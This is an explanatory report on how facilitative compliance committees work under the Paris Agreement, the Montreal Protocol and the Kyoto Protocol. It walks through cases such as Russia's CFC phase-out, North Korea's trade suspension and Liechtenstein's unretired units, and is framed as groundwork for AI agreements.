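# Facilitative compliance committees in environmental treaties and their fit for AI agreements

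## What is a treaty compliance committee, and why not use a court?

A treaty compliance committee is a standing body that considers whether a treaty's member states are meeting their obligations, and what to do when they are not. Most such committees belong to environmental treaties, some of which call them "implementation committees". The committee asks a government what went wrong and offers advice or a way to get help, rather than hearing lawsuits. A penalty can follow only under some treaties. The same design is a candidate for agreements on artificial intelligence, if it can handle information that states keep secret.

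The compliance committee of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, opened its first two cases in April 2023. Iceland had not submitted its two-yearly report on the climate finance it expected to provide to developing countries. The Holy See had no national climate plan on file. On 5 May the committee's co-chairs wrote to both governments, asked for information by 30 June and offered a consultation. The Holy See submitted its plan on 31 May and Iceland its report on 30 June. In September the committee thanked them and declared both issues resolved, according to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC)'s *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2023).

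Climate Home News' *Paris agreement's police force begins with rebuke to Vatican* (2023) treated the letters as a reprimand, although Christina Voigt, a co-chair of the committee, told the outlet that she expected a dialogue and that the problem would be "easily remedied". The Climate Litigation Database lists the episode like a lawsuit, as *PAICC v. The Holy See NDC (NDC Disclosure)*, with PAICC standing for the committee. But there was no claimant and no judgment, and the two governments risked little beyond being named in an annual report. The case was also about as easy as a committee could get, since it concerned two missing documents, one of them owed by a state of 825 people that had ratified the Agreement only seven months before.

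### The ordinary remedies

One older response to a broken treaty in international law is to stop performing it in return. The general law of treaties, which states codified in 1969, allows this only after a "material" breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has many members, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state that broke it. Any other state can suspend the treaty for itself only if the breach radically changes the position of every member, a rule whose drafters had disarmament in mind. States that invoke these rights must give written notice and normally wait at least three months for objections.

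A late report would seldom reach that threshold. When a breach does reach it, suspension tends to make matters worse. If a country produces more of an ozone-depleting chemical than its limit permits, a neighbour that retaliates by producing more too thins the ozone layer over its own population. The 1969 rules already forbid such retaliation for humanitarian provisions that protect people. They make no such exception for the atmosphere, though much the same reasoning applies.

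Countermeasures are more flexible. An injured state withholds something it owes the wrongdoer, possibly under an unrelated treaty, until the wrongdoer returns to compliance. Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley, three legal scholars who have analysed the Paris committee, consider countermeasures a poor match for environmental protection because states owe these duties jointly to one another, in a common interest, rather than reciprocally. A trade countermeasure would not add to pollution, but the state taking it would bear the burden alone while all the others shared the benefit. Lawyers also still dispute whether a state that has not itself been injured may take countermeasures at all.

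That leaves arbitration and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. Both need the consent of the states involved, given either in advance or for the single dispute. Environmental treaties do provide for them. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compilation *Compliance-Related Texts and Decisions of Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which runs to 2010, has a section on dispute settlement for eleven of its twelve treaties. But usually no state comes forward to bring a claim. When one country's emissions add slightly to a global harm, no other country can easily show that the breach caused its own losses. A state without a special injury may still be able to invoke a duty owed to all, but it would bear the expense and diplomatic friction alone. A judgment would also do little for a government that had filed no emissions inventory because it had nobody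 to compile one.

States can still go to court, and their options there have recently expanded somewhat. In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by an environmental law network, explains that a state that breaches its climate obligations must stop, guarantee that it will not repeat the breach, and make full reparation to injured states. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the opinion is not binding but confirms that the general rules on state responsibility apply to climate law. To claim reparation, however, a state must still prove its injury and bring the case in a court with jurisdiction over the defendant.

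Concern about participation gave governments another reason to avoid penalties. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, most states in the Paris negotiations thought that sanctions would discourage participation and so encourage free riding, in which a country stays outside the treaty but benefits from other countries' cuts. A member facing a penalty might also leave. The argument is plausible, but it also suits governments that would rather not face penalties themselves.

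### How a case runs

In these treaties, a Party is a state, or a body such as the European Union, that has accepted the treaty's obligations. The Parties govern the treaty through a regular meeting called the Conference of the Parties (in some treaties, the Meeting of the Parties). A permanent staff, the secretariat, collects the Parties' reports and supports the treaty's bodies. The compliance committee reports to the Conference and is much smaller; the Paris Agreement's committee has twelve members and twelve alternates. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer provided the first model in 1990. Later treaties adapted it, but a case goes through roughly the same stages in most of them.

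A case begins with a trigger, the act or event that brings a Party's conduct before the committee. In a self-referral, a Party reports its own difficulty. Some treaties also let another Party, the secretariat or members of the public start a case. Under the Paris Agreement, the secretariat usually triggers a case by giving the committee a list of who has filed which documents, which the committee checks for gaps.

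The next step is to screen the matter and decide whether it deserves a case. Under the workplan in UNFCCC's *Report of the 9th meeting* (2023), a self-referral goes through a preliminary examination. The test for missed filing deadlines is cruder. In April 2025, two months after new climate plans were due, the Paris committee took no action against six Parties whose plans had arrived late but before its meeting ended. It opened cases on the 171 that had sent no plan, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025).

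The Party then receives a letter and has time to reply. It can explain itself, ask for more time or request a meeting with the committee. By July 2025, 23 Parties had answered the letters about climate plans. Parties described difficulties including shortages of staff and money, missing emissions data, poor coordination between ministries, changes of government and armed conflict. The committee could discuss all of these with them, but told them it had no power to move the deadline.

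Committees usually deliberate on individual cases behind closed doors. The members of the Paris committee try to reach consensus but can decide by a three-quarters majority if they fail. They may make a finding, a formal conclusion that a Party has or has not met an obligation. In simple reporting cases, the committee can record a failure before it contacts the government, as it did with the Holy See's missing plan and Iceland's missing report. The Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty, reached findings through a procedure closer to a trial, even when the failure was a late document. In 2018, the enforcement branch of the Kyoto committee formally determined that Monaco was in non-compliance after long delays in its emissions inventories, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

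The committee can then respond in two ways. A facilitative measure helps the Party comply, for example through advice, an introduction to a funding body, or an action plan, which is a timetable for returning to compliance. An enforcement consequence puts the Party at a disadvantage, for example by suspending a right under the treaty. The Paris committee cannot impose enforcement consequences. It can talk with the Party, help it approach sources of finance and technology, make recommendations, propose an action plan and, for certain mandatory duties, issue findings of fact.

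Follow-up is the last stage and can be the longest. In July 2026 the Paris committee decided to write individually to Parties whose cases were still open, especially those that had missed a filing date they had set themselves. Twelve other Parties had never answered any of its notifications, despite several reminders. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) says that the committee invited those twelve to a consultation and postponed, for the second time, deciding whether to name them. Nearly every measure on the list requires the Party to talk, so a procedure of this kind has difficulty with Parties that don't reply.

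### Cannot comply, or will not

The design reflects a view of why states break treaties that Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, but fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack money or expertise, or because the changes they promised take time. If they are right, it makes sense to clarify the rules and help states follow them, and penalties will achieve little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks high largely because many treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. When a treaty requires real sacrifice, they argued, a state can gain by cheating and will comply only if the penalty is large enough to cancel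 that gain.

The Paris cases appear to fit the Chayes account fairly well. Committee members disagreed about which countries count as "developed" for the finance report that Iceland had missed, which is the kind of ambiguity the Chayeses described, and the 2025 replies listed many gaps in capacity. But most of the 171 Parties had not yet replied, and a government that had made no effort would have good reason to blame a shortage of staff. Filing a plan is also much easier than cutting emissions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could accept everything in these cases and still expect the method to fail once an obligation became demanding.

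### What a committee's output is worth in law

Compliance committees mostly make recommendations. A committee usually reports to the Conference of the Parties, which decides on any measure that would hurt a Party. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that under the Paris Agreement, the result depends on whether the Party is willing to act on the committee's recommendations.

Many committees were also set up by a decision of the Parties rather than by the treaty text. The Montreal Protocol only required its Parties to work out a procedure, which they adopted by decision in 1990 and revised in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol required a formal amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, yet its Parties adopted theirs by decision in 2005. A decision is quicker because no parliament has to ratify it and the Parties can revise it at a later meeting. But a Party facing a penalty can question whether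 anyone had the authority to impose it.

A firmer legal basis does not necessarily give a committee stronger powers. Article 15 of the Paris Agreement establishes the Paris committee in the treaty itself, but the detailed rules of 2018 bar it from acting as an enforcement or dispute settlement mechanism. Kyoto's committee had harsher powers despite its weaker legal basis.

A treaty obligation remains binding even when the committee's response to a breach is only a recommendation. The Holy See, for example, was bound to file a climate plan whatever the committee recommended, and the law of state responsibility still applies to a breach. Committees and courts can therefore coexist. UNEP found no authoritative definition of a compliance mechanism and adopted a broad one with four components: information for reviewing each Party's performance, a multilateral procedure for considering non-compliance,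 measures in response, and dispute settlement.

The founding dates below come from the decisions in UNEP's compilation, except for the Paris committee's. "Largely" marks a regime whose harshest specified measure is a caution or a public statement. In 2010, the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on chemicals still had no compliance procedure, and negotiations on a mercury treaty, later the Minamata Convention, were just beginning, so all three committees are more recent.

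| Treaty | Subject | Committee or procedure created | Purely facilitative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone layer | 1990, revised 1992 | No: the Parties can suspend treaty rights |
| Aarhus Convention | Public access to environmental information, decisions and justice | 2002 | No: the Parties can suspend treaty privileges |
| Basel Convention | Hazardous waste | 2002 | Largely |
| Cartagena Protocol | Genetically modified organisms | 2004 | Largely |
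| Kyoto Protocol | Greenhouse gas emissions | 2005 | No: it has an enforcement branch |
| London Protocol | Dumping of waste at sea | 2007 | Largely |
| Paris Agreement | Climate change | 2015, detailed rules 2018 | Yes |

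## How did the Montreal Protocol combine pressure with money and technical help?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 sets falling limits on how much of certain chemicals each Party may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. The first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigeration and foam, and halons, used to fight fires. The Protocol later added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs but still damage ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. Developing countries have later deadlines and can draw on a fund to meet them.

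The negotiators expected breaches but ran out of time to agree on how to handle them. According to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, the United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the talks, and some Europeans took it for a bargaining tactic. A group of legal experts drafted the procedure afterwards, without a particular model in mind, and the provisional version of 1990 had a committee of five. Norway and others wanted something tougher, so the experts resumed drafting. The final version of 1992 had a committee of ten, and the Parties revised the procedure in 1998. Most governments took little interest in the drafting, which Victor thinks probably helped.

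### Ten governments and a data report

The Implementation Committee consists of ten governments rather than independent experts. The Meeting of the Parties elects them for two-year terms from the different regions, and they normally meet twice a year. Under the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a Party that is struggling to comply can start a case, as can another Party or the secretariat. A committee member involved in a case may not help draft or adopt the recommendation on it.

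In practice, most of the work starts with the production and trade data that each Party reports by 30 September for the previous year. The secretariat compares the figures with the Party's limit and, if they are too high, writes to ask why. If the Party does not reply within three months, or longer if the case requires it, the matter goes to the committee. Victor found that nobody filed a formal submission from 1990 until 1995. The committee instead spent much of its time on missing reports. It invited 16 Parties that persistently failed to report to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before.

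### From an excess to an action plan

The case of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines shows how the process works today. For 2024 the country reported HFC consumption equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 25,280. It explained the excess and offered a plan to return to compliance in 2035, which the Parties found too slow. In November 2025 they asked for a revised plan and said that international assistance should continue while the country worked towards its limits, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). They also cautioned that they might ask exporters to cut off its HFC supply if it failed to meet those limits.

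By then the government had restricted imports. Its 2025 consumption was under the limit, but businesses that service cooling equipment struggled to meet demand, so the government raised the import quota somewhat for 2026. With help from UNEP, it wrote a new plan to return to compliance by 2027, with mandatory training for technicians and controls on imports of equipment using the HFCs that cause the most warming. In July 2026 the committee forwarded the plan to the Meeting of the Parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

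An action plan normally contains benchmarks, often a maximum tonnage for each year, so the committee can check progress against the Party's next data report. The process can take years. In 2015 the Parties noted a plan under which Libya would meet its HCFC limits from 2022. They closed the case in November 2025, after Libya had kept to the plan.

The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries finance. The fund's own Executive Committee of 14 governments approves projects, and UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank carry them out. Some projects pay a manufacturer of foam or air conditioners to convert its production line to another chemical. Others train refrigeration technicians, or help a ministry set up import licences and collect the data that the treaty requires. A government that cannot collect this data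 may not know whether it is in compliance, so help with reporting often has to come first.

The Fund started in 1990 with contributions of US$240 million. In 2023 the Parties agreed on a budget of just under US$1 billion for the next three years, the largest so far, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The Ozone Secretariat puts the budget for 2027–2029 at US$695 million, of which US$335 million is left over from earlier years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at between US$1.2 billion and US$1.7 billion.

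The Implementation Committee cannot spend the Fund's money, but the two bodies exchange information, and Fund staff attend the committee's meetings. Victor describes how the committee helped make funding conditional on a country reporting its first set of data. By 1996 only one country, Mauritania, had been threatened with losing its funding, and the threat worked almost at once.

### Russia and its neighbours

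The first hard test came from countries that the Fund could not help. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty in 1988 as an industrial country, with full obligations and no right to assistance. Russia inherited that status and, within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution, ratified amendments that added to its obligations. In 1992 the Parties brought forward the deadline for ending CFC production and consumption in industrial countries to 1 January 1996, using an "adjustment", which binds Parties without ratification.

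In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine jointly announced that they might fail to meet their obligations. The response mattered to other countries too. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) cites an expert assessment that Russia was the region's only producer of the controlled chemicals and the main supplier to at least 20 countries with economies in transition.

The committee treated the joint statement as a self-referral and consulted Russian officials. That December the Parties adopted a package over Russia's objections. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could keep exporting the chemicals to industrial-country Parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping of former Soviet republics, but had to make sure that those countries did not re-export them to other Parties. The Parties also recommended international aid for Russia,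 which would have to report on its progress every year. If questions arose about its reports or conduct, payment of the aid would depend on settling them with the committee.

The aid came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund for environmental projects. Under the GEF's strategy, a country with an open case needed the endorsement of the committee and the secretariat to receive ozone funding. The committee had no budget and its recommendations were not binding, but this requirement gave it leverage over a large state. Russia owed the Multilateral Fund more than US$54 million in contributions and argued that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help.

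Russian consumption of the main CFCs fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 tonnes in 1996, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. (These are "ODP tonnes", which weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone.) Russia was still in breach because the phase-out deadline had passed. In 1998 the Parties noted its commitments to cut consumption to 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and to end production and consumption by 1 June 2000. They supported further aid but warned that they would consider trade measures if Russia missed those dates. The World Bank planned GEF grants of up to US$60 million to convert Russian users of the chemicals, and a companion project to close the factories that made them. The factories shut around the end of 2000, about six months late.

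It is hard to say how much of this was due to the package. The World Bank figures show consumption falling from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 10,000 in 1998. They are in unweighted tonnes and cover all the controlled chemicals together, so the two series are not directly comparable, but much of the fall clearly came before the Parties acted, while the Russian economy was collapsing. The early benchmarks were also loose. Russia's plan allowed it to produce 28,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1996, and it produced 16,770. The aid probably mattered more at the end, when somebody had to pay to close the plants permanently so that their owners could not increase production again once demand recovered.

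### The caseload in 2025 and 2026

Reporting is now almost universal. By the legal deadline of 30 September 2025, 170 of 198 Parties had reported their 2024 data, and a month later 194 had. By July 2026 only Armenia's report was missing. Compliance with the limits is also high. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note on the HFC rules, states that almost all Parties have met their first HFC targets.

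The remaining cases varied. Zambia found that it had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and it was within its limit after correcting the error. Cabo Verde reported HFC consumption of almost three times its limit and had not answered the secretariat's letter or reminder. Tajikistan had not sent the action plan the Parties had requested.

Some apparent breaches disappear when a Party revises its baseline, the past consumption from which the treaty calculates its limit. In November 2025 the Parties approved new baseline data for eleven countries, which confirmed that two of them, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco, had been in compliance. Mali, which had reported consuming more than four times its HFC limit, wants to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent. Its only supporting documents were signed declarations from importers, so the committee asked for more evidence.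 Armenia has failed to substantiate a similar request at five meetings in a row. Many of these corrections are probably honest, because record-keeping in the baseline years was poor, but they make the compliance rate harder to interpret.

In one of two cases involving national security, Israel referred itself to the committee after consuming 4.33 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60. It explained that a wartime emergency order had lifted import limits for defence and medical uses, where it had no feasible alternative to older cooling systems. The order expired in October 2025, and consumption for that year was 0.47 tonnes. Israel promised to retire old cooling systems in the defence sector by the end of 2027. The committee could follow this from national totals and a general explanation, without learning where the equipment was or what it cooled.

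Somalia had more trouble because it wanted to revise its baseline and needed documents to support the change. Its intelligence agency monitors imports of chemicals and certain gases and keeps the records. The secretariat explained how the committee protects confidential data, but Somali officials still doubted that they could obtain some of the documents. The committee repeated its request and set a new date.

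North Korea's case has gone the furthest. The country had promised to produce no HCFCs in 2023 but produced 24.77 ODP tonnes, and it consumed 57.76 ODP tonnes against a promised maximum of 33.20. After years of reminders and cautions, the Parties suspended HCFC trade with it in November 2025, the first time they had suspended any Party's treaty rights. The direct effect was probably small, because no Party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, although a few had imported small amounts from it in 2025.

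North Korean officials told the secretariat in July 2026 that their country could not comply without outside help, which UN Security Council sanctions prevented. The country's earlier action plan had not explicitly mentioned the sanctions, so the explanation may be partly self-serving. But the agencies confirmed that the sanctions had ended all their phase-out projects there. The committee asked the secretariat to study what the sanctions still permitted and whether an online workshop was feasible.

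### How much credit does the committee deserve?

The ozone treaty had several advantages that a committee could not have created. Chemical companies developed substitutes for most uses within a few years. Fairly few firms made the chemicals, so governments knew whom to regulate, and customs officers could license imports and exports. In 2025 the Parties attributed the phase-out of most controlled substances largely to these licensing systems.

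Trade rules also penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty. Parties may not trade controlled chemicals with states that have not joined or have not accepted the relevant amendments. A country that refused to join would have lost access to suppliers and customers, which removed much of the incentive to free-ride. Russia broke this rule in 2009 by exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a state covered by the ban. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27*, the Parties took no further action because Russia had since tightened its regulations.

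Victor concluded in 1996 that the committee's direct influence was evident only where Parties could comply fairly easily. He credited it with improving data reporting, but considered the Fund's money even more important in developing countries. The later record is broadly consistent with that view. Saint Vincent had help available and responded within months, while North Korea had none and did not comply. The two governments differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little. The committee contributed by noticing problems early, agreeing a timetable and giving funders a reason to pay or to wait.

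The Montreal Protocol's mix of pressure, money and technical help could not work when the data were wrong. The Protocol banned worldwide production of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam, from 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

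The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists and campaigners had found the problem, not the committee, which depends on national reports. Illegal factories do not report their output to their governments. The committee may gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and in July 2026 a secretariat official knew of no case in which it had done so. Lack of money was not an obvious explanation for the illegal production, since China had already received support from the Fund to close its CFC plants. Victor had noticed the committee's weakness two decades earlier, when he wrote that it chased missing data but paid little attention to the quality of the data it received.

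A similar discrepancy now exists for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making one of the HCFCs. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than Parties report. The Fund has set aside US$9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring. But in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the Parties only encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for further analysis. They could not agree on the operating arrangements for countries that might host new monitoring stations.

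## How did the Kyoto Protocol's facilitative and enforcement branches work, and what happened when they were used?

Under the Montreal Protocol, the same committee offers help and recommends threats. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, split these jobs between two branches of one committee. The facilitative branch gave advice, while the enforcement branch decided whether a country had broken its obligations and applied consequences that the Parties had fixed in advance.

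The Protocol set emission targets only for developed countries, a group that included Russia and other former communist states. Each received a budget of units for the five years from 2008 to 2012, with one unit for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. Afterwards, it had to "retire" as many units as it had emitted, by moving them into an account where they could not be used again. A country that had exceeded its budget could buy units from a country with a surplus, or earn them by paying for emission cuts abroad. The harshest penalties took away units or the right to trade them.

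### Who handled what

UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) sets out most of the design of the two branches. Each branch has ten members: one from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states, and two more each from developed and developing countries. Members serve as individuals, and those in the enforcement branch need legal experience.

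The enforcement branch deals only with developed countries. It decides whether they have met their emission targets, whether they estimate and report their emissions properly, and whether they qualify for emissions trading. It also rules on disputes in which expert reviewers want to correct a country's figures and the country objects.

The facilitative branch handles the remaining questions, including whether countries use trading to supplement cuts at home and how they limit the harm their climate policies do to developing countries. It can also warn a country that seems likely to miss its target. Until the first budget period began in 2008, it could give early advice on emissions inventories too. After that, a country with poor data, the most common problem in practice, faced the enforcement branch, which could penalise it.

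A case can begin when a Party refers itself, when another Party submits a complaint with supporting information, or when an expert review team finds a problem while checking a developed country's reports. The branch screens out questions that are trivial, poorly supported or not based on a treaty requirement, though self-referrals skip this test.

Both branches try to reach consensus and can otherwise decide by three-quarters of the votes cast. The enforcement branch also needs a majority of its voting members from developed countries and a majority of those from developing countries. The formula for choosing its ten members tends to produce four from developed countries and six from developing countries. When all ten vote, eight votes meet the three-quarters requirement, but the decision still fails if both opponents are from developed countries, because only half of that group supports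 it. Two members from developing countries could not block a decision this way, because the other four would still be a majority of their group. The rule therefore gave extra protection to the only countries that the branch could penalise.

### Thirty-five weeks, or fourteen

The rules set a time limit for nearly every step. Cases about whether a country may take part in emissions trading follow an expedited procedure. The table shows the maximum total number of weeks for a case that uses every stage.

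| Stage | Ordinary case | Expedited case |
|---|---|---|
| Branch screens the question | 3 | 2 |
| Party sends its written submission | 10 | 4 |
| Branch holds a hearing | 4 | 2 |
| Branch adopts a preliminary finding | 4 | 0 |
| Party replies to the finding | 10 | 4 |
| Branch adopts its final decision | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 14 |

The zero appears because the branch must issue its expedited preliminary finding within six weeks of the notice that opens the case, and the submission and hearing can take all six. Neither total includes the days it takes to send notices, and the branch can extend the ordinary limits.

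The enforcement branch's procedure resembles a trial. The Party can bring expert witnesses, hearings are public unless the branch decides otherwise, and the branch must give reasons. A Party cannot stall by staying silent, because the branch must confirm its preliminary finding at once if the Party does not reply. The Paris Agreement's committee has no equivalent rule.

A Party can appeal only a decision about its emission target, only on the ground that it was denied due process, and only within 45 days. The Conference of the Parties can override the decision by a three-quarters majority, but must then send the case back to the enforcement branch. The decision stands while the appeal is pending.

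### The price of a breach

If a country fails to meet its reporting requirements, the enforcement branch declares it in non-compliance and requires an action plan within three months. The plan must explain the causes and set out remedies that take no more than a year. A country that does not meet the conditions for emissions trading is suspended from trading until it has fixed the problem.

A country over its emissions budget first gets a grace period, ending 100 days after the date set for completing the final expert review, in which to buy the units it lacks. If it is still short, it must produce an action plan and may not sell units. The branch also deducts 1.3 times the excess from the country's budget for the next period:

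deduction = 1.3 × (emissions − units available to cover them)

Suppose a country ends the period 10 million tonnes over its budget. It loses 13 million units from its next budget, 10 million to make up for the excess and 3 million as a penalty, so a budget of 500 million falls to 487 million. This works rather like a loan with interest of 30 per cent over five years, or about 5.4 per cent a year. A government might well accept that rate if it expected units to become cheaper.

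The deduction also requires a next budget, which governments negotiate themselves. A country that expected to lose 13 million units could ask for a target that was looser by the same amount. The economist Scott Barrett raised this problem in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), before the Protocol took effect. The 2001 rules had left even the penalty rate for later periods to a future amendment.

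Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. If one of them had exceeded its emissions budget for the first period, it would have had no second-period budget to take the deduction from. The amendment that created the second period's targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period, and there is no third period. A state that leaves the treaty also avoids the deduction.

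The ban on selling units is weak for a different reason. A country that has emitted too much is normally a buyer, so the ban has little effect on it. Losing all trading rights, which happens when a country fails the eligibility conditions, could hurt a country with surplus units much more.

### The enforcement cases

UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases. The eight from the first budget period all began with a question from expert reviewers.

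| Party | Problem | Decision | Months from decision to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system for estimating emissions | April 2008: trading suspended | 7 |
| Canada | National registry for holding units | June 2008: no further action | None |
| Croatia | Extra emissions counted in its 1990 baseline | November 2009: trading suspended | 26 |
| Bulgaria | National system | June 2010: trading suspended | 7 |
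| Romania | National system | August 2011: trading suspended | 11 |
| Ukraine | National system | October 2011: trading suspended | 5 |
| Lithuania | National system | December 2011: trading suspended | 10 |
| Slovakia | National system | August 2012: non-compliance, plan required | 11 |

None of these cases was about excess emissions. Canada had set up its registry by the time the branch considered its case, so the branch dropped the case. In most of the others, reviewers doubted that the government had the staff, data and legal arrangements to produce a reliable inventory. Governments can fix such problems within a year, and most did.

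The suspensions probably helped, because Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had spare units after their economies shrank post-1990 and could not sell them while suspended. But the remedy was fairly cheap, so these cases don't show that the enforcement branch could have forced a government to make a costly change. Victor saw the same limit in the early Montreal committee.

Croatia took the longest because it disputed the rule itself. An earlier decision under the parent climate convention had let it add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions, and the enforcement branch held that this did not count under the Protocol. Croatia appealed to the Conference of the Parties, withdrew the appeal in 2011, and regained its trading rights in 2012.

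The four later cases concerned Monaco, Kazakhstan, Liechtenstein and, for a second time, Ukraine. In September 2016, the enforcement branch refused to refer Ukraine's second case to the facilitative branch. It had also refused to refer the cases of Romania and Lithuania, on the ground that a breach of a mandatory requirement was still unresolved. The rules allow a referral at any time "where appropriate", but by 2017 the enforcement branch had never found one appropriate.

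### Liechtenstein and the 1,558,777 units

Countries had until 9 September 2023 to retire their units for the second period. Liechtenstein needed to retire 1,558,777 and held more than that, but retired none. It told the reviewers that it had missed the deadline because of changes in its registry system. According to UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2025), it later also cited turnover in leadership, knowledge lost in the handover, problems getting access to the registry and poor communication.

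The case reached the enforcement branch on 24 May 2024. Liechtenstein did not ask for a hearing or make a written submission at first, but its representative told the branch that it would retire the units as soon as it could. By then the obstacle was technical, because the international transaction log, the central system that checks every movement of units, was no longer accepting retirements.

On 31 October 2024 the enforcement branch adopted a preliminary finding that Liechtenstein was not in compliance, and on 4 February 2025 it confirmed the finding. The case had by then taken almost 37 weeks, longer than the full ordinary timetable, even though Liechtenstein had skipped the first submission and the hearing.

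The branch then applied the consequences for exceeding an emissions budget. Because Liechtenstein had retired no units, all its emissions counted as excess on paper. The branch ordered 1.3 times that amount, about 2.03 million tonnes, to be deducted from the "subsequent commitment period", although no such period exists. It also suspended Liechtenstein's right to sell units, but noted that the country could not have sold any even if reinstated, because the deadline for trading had passed.

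Liechtenstein still had to submit an action plan, which it did on 7 May. The plan covered staff training, handover rules and clearer lines of responsibility, and the branch approved it on 2 June. At a 45-minute meeting on 23 June, the branch invited the log's administrator to let Liechtenstein retire the units as an exception, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025).

Liechtenstein was to report back by 11 August and did so on 25 August. It retired the units on 9 September 2025, exactly two years after the original deadline. The branch closed the case later that month, and its reasons, given in UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025), do not mention the deduction.

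The penalized government in this case had enough units and wanted to hand them over. It needed someone to reopen the system, and a facilitative body could also have asked for that. The formal finding may have made the exception easier to justify, but reaching it took most of the time.

### Advice with few takers

In the facilitative branch's first case, in May 2006, South Africa complained about 15 developed countries that were late with their national communications, the periodic reports on their climate policies. It acted on behalf of the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries. The 15 included Canada, France, Germany and Russia. The branch dropped Latvia and Slovenia, which had since filed their reports. It could not reach a three-quarters majority either to proceed with the other 13 cases or to stop, according to the UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch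 of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017).

Late reports remained a problem. In 2007 and again in 2009, the committee asked the Conference of the Parties what it could do about them. The Parties expressed concern and urged the late countries to file, but did not answer the question. In 2010, still without guidance, the branch wrote to Monaco and offered help with an overdue report. Monaco promised the report for early November, missed that date, received a second letter and filed in March 2011.

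In 2014 Monaco was late with its next report. The branch wrote again, and Monaco explained the delay and declined any support. Slovenia was also late, but filed before the branch had to write. The letters may have sped up reporting a little, but Monaco was late again and came before the enforcement branch a few years later over its overdue emissions inventories.

The branch also considered early warnings for Italy, Austria and Croatia. It first decided it had too little information, then concluded in 2014 that all three were on track. As of mid-2017, no country had referred itself to either branch, and no outside organisation had sent the facilitative branch any information. In 2016 its members were still discussing how to make its role "more visible and attractive to Parties".

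Few countries wanted help from Kyoto's facilitative branch, partly because it had no counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. It could help a country look for assistance but had none of its own to give. Developing countries had no emission targets, and most of the obligations the branch oversaw belonged to developed countries, which could usually afford their own experts.

### Canada leaves

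Canada was the facilitative branch's hardest test. Its target was to cut emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but they had instead risen well above 1990 levels. In 2011 the branch noticed that a review of Canada's reports pointed to a possible breach. The branch agreed on working arrangements for early warnings only in February 2012, with less than a year of the five-year budget period left.

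Canada had already given notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Peter Kent, then environment minister, said that meeting the target would mean sending about C$14 billion to other countries. The chair of the facilitative branch nevertheless wrote on 9 February 2012 to offer a dialogue. Canada replied in April that it saw little value in one, given its withdrawal. The branch closed the matter in October.

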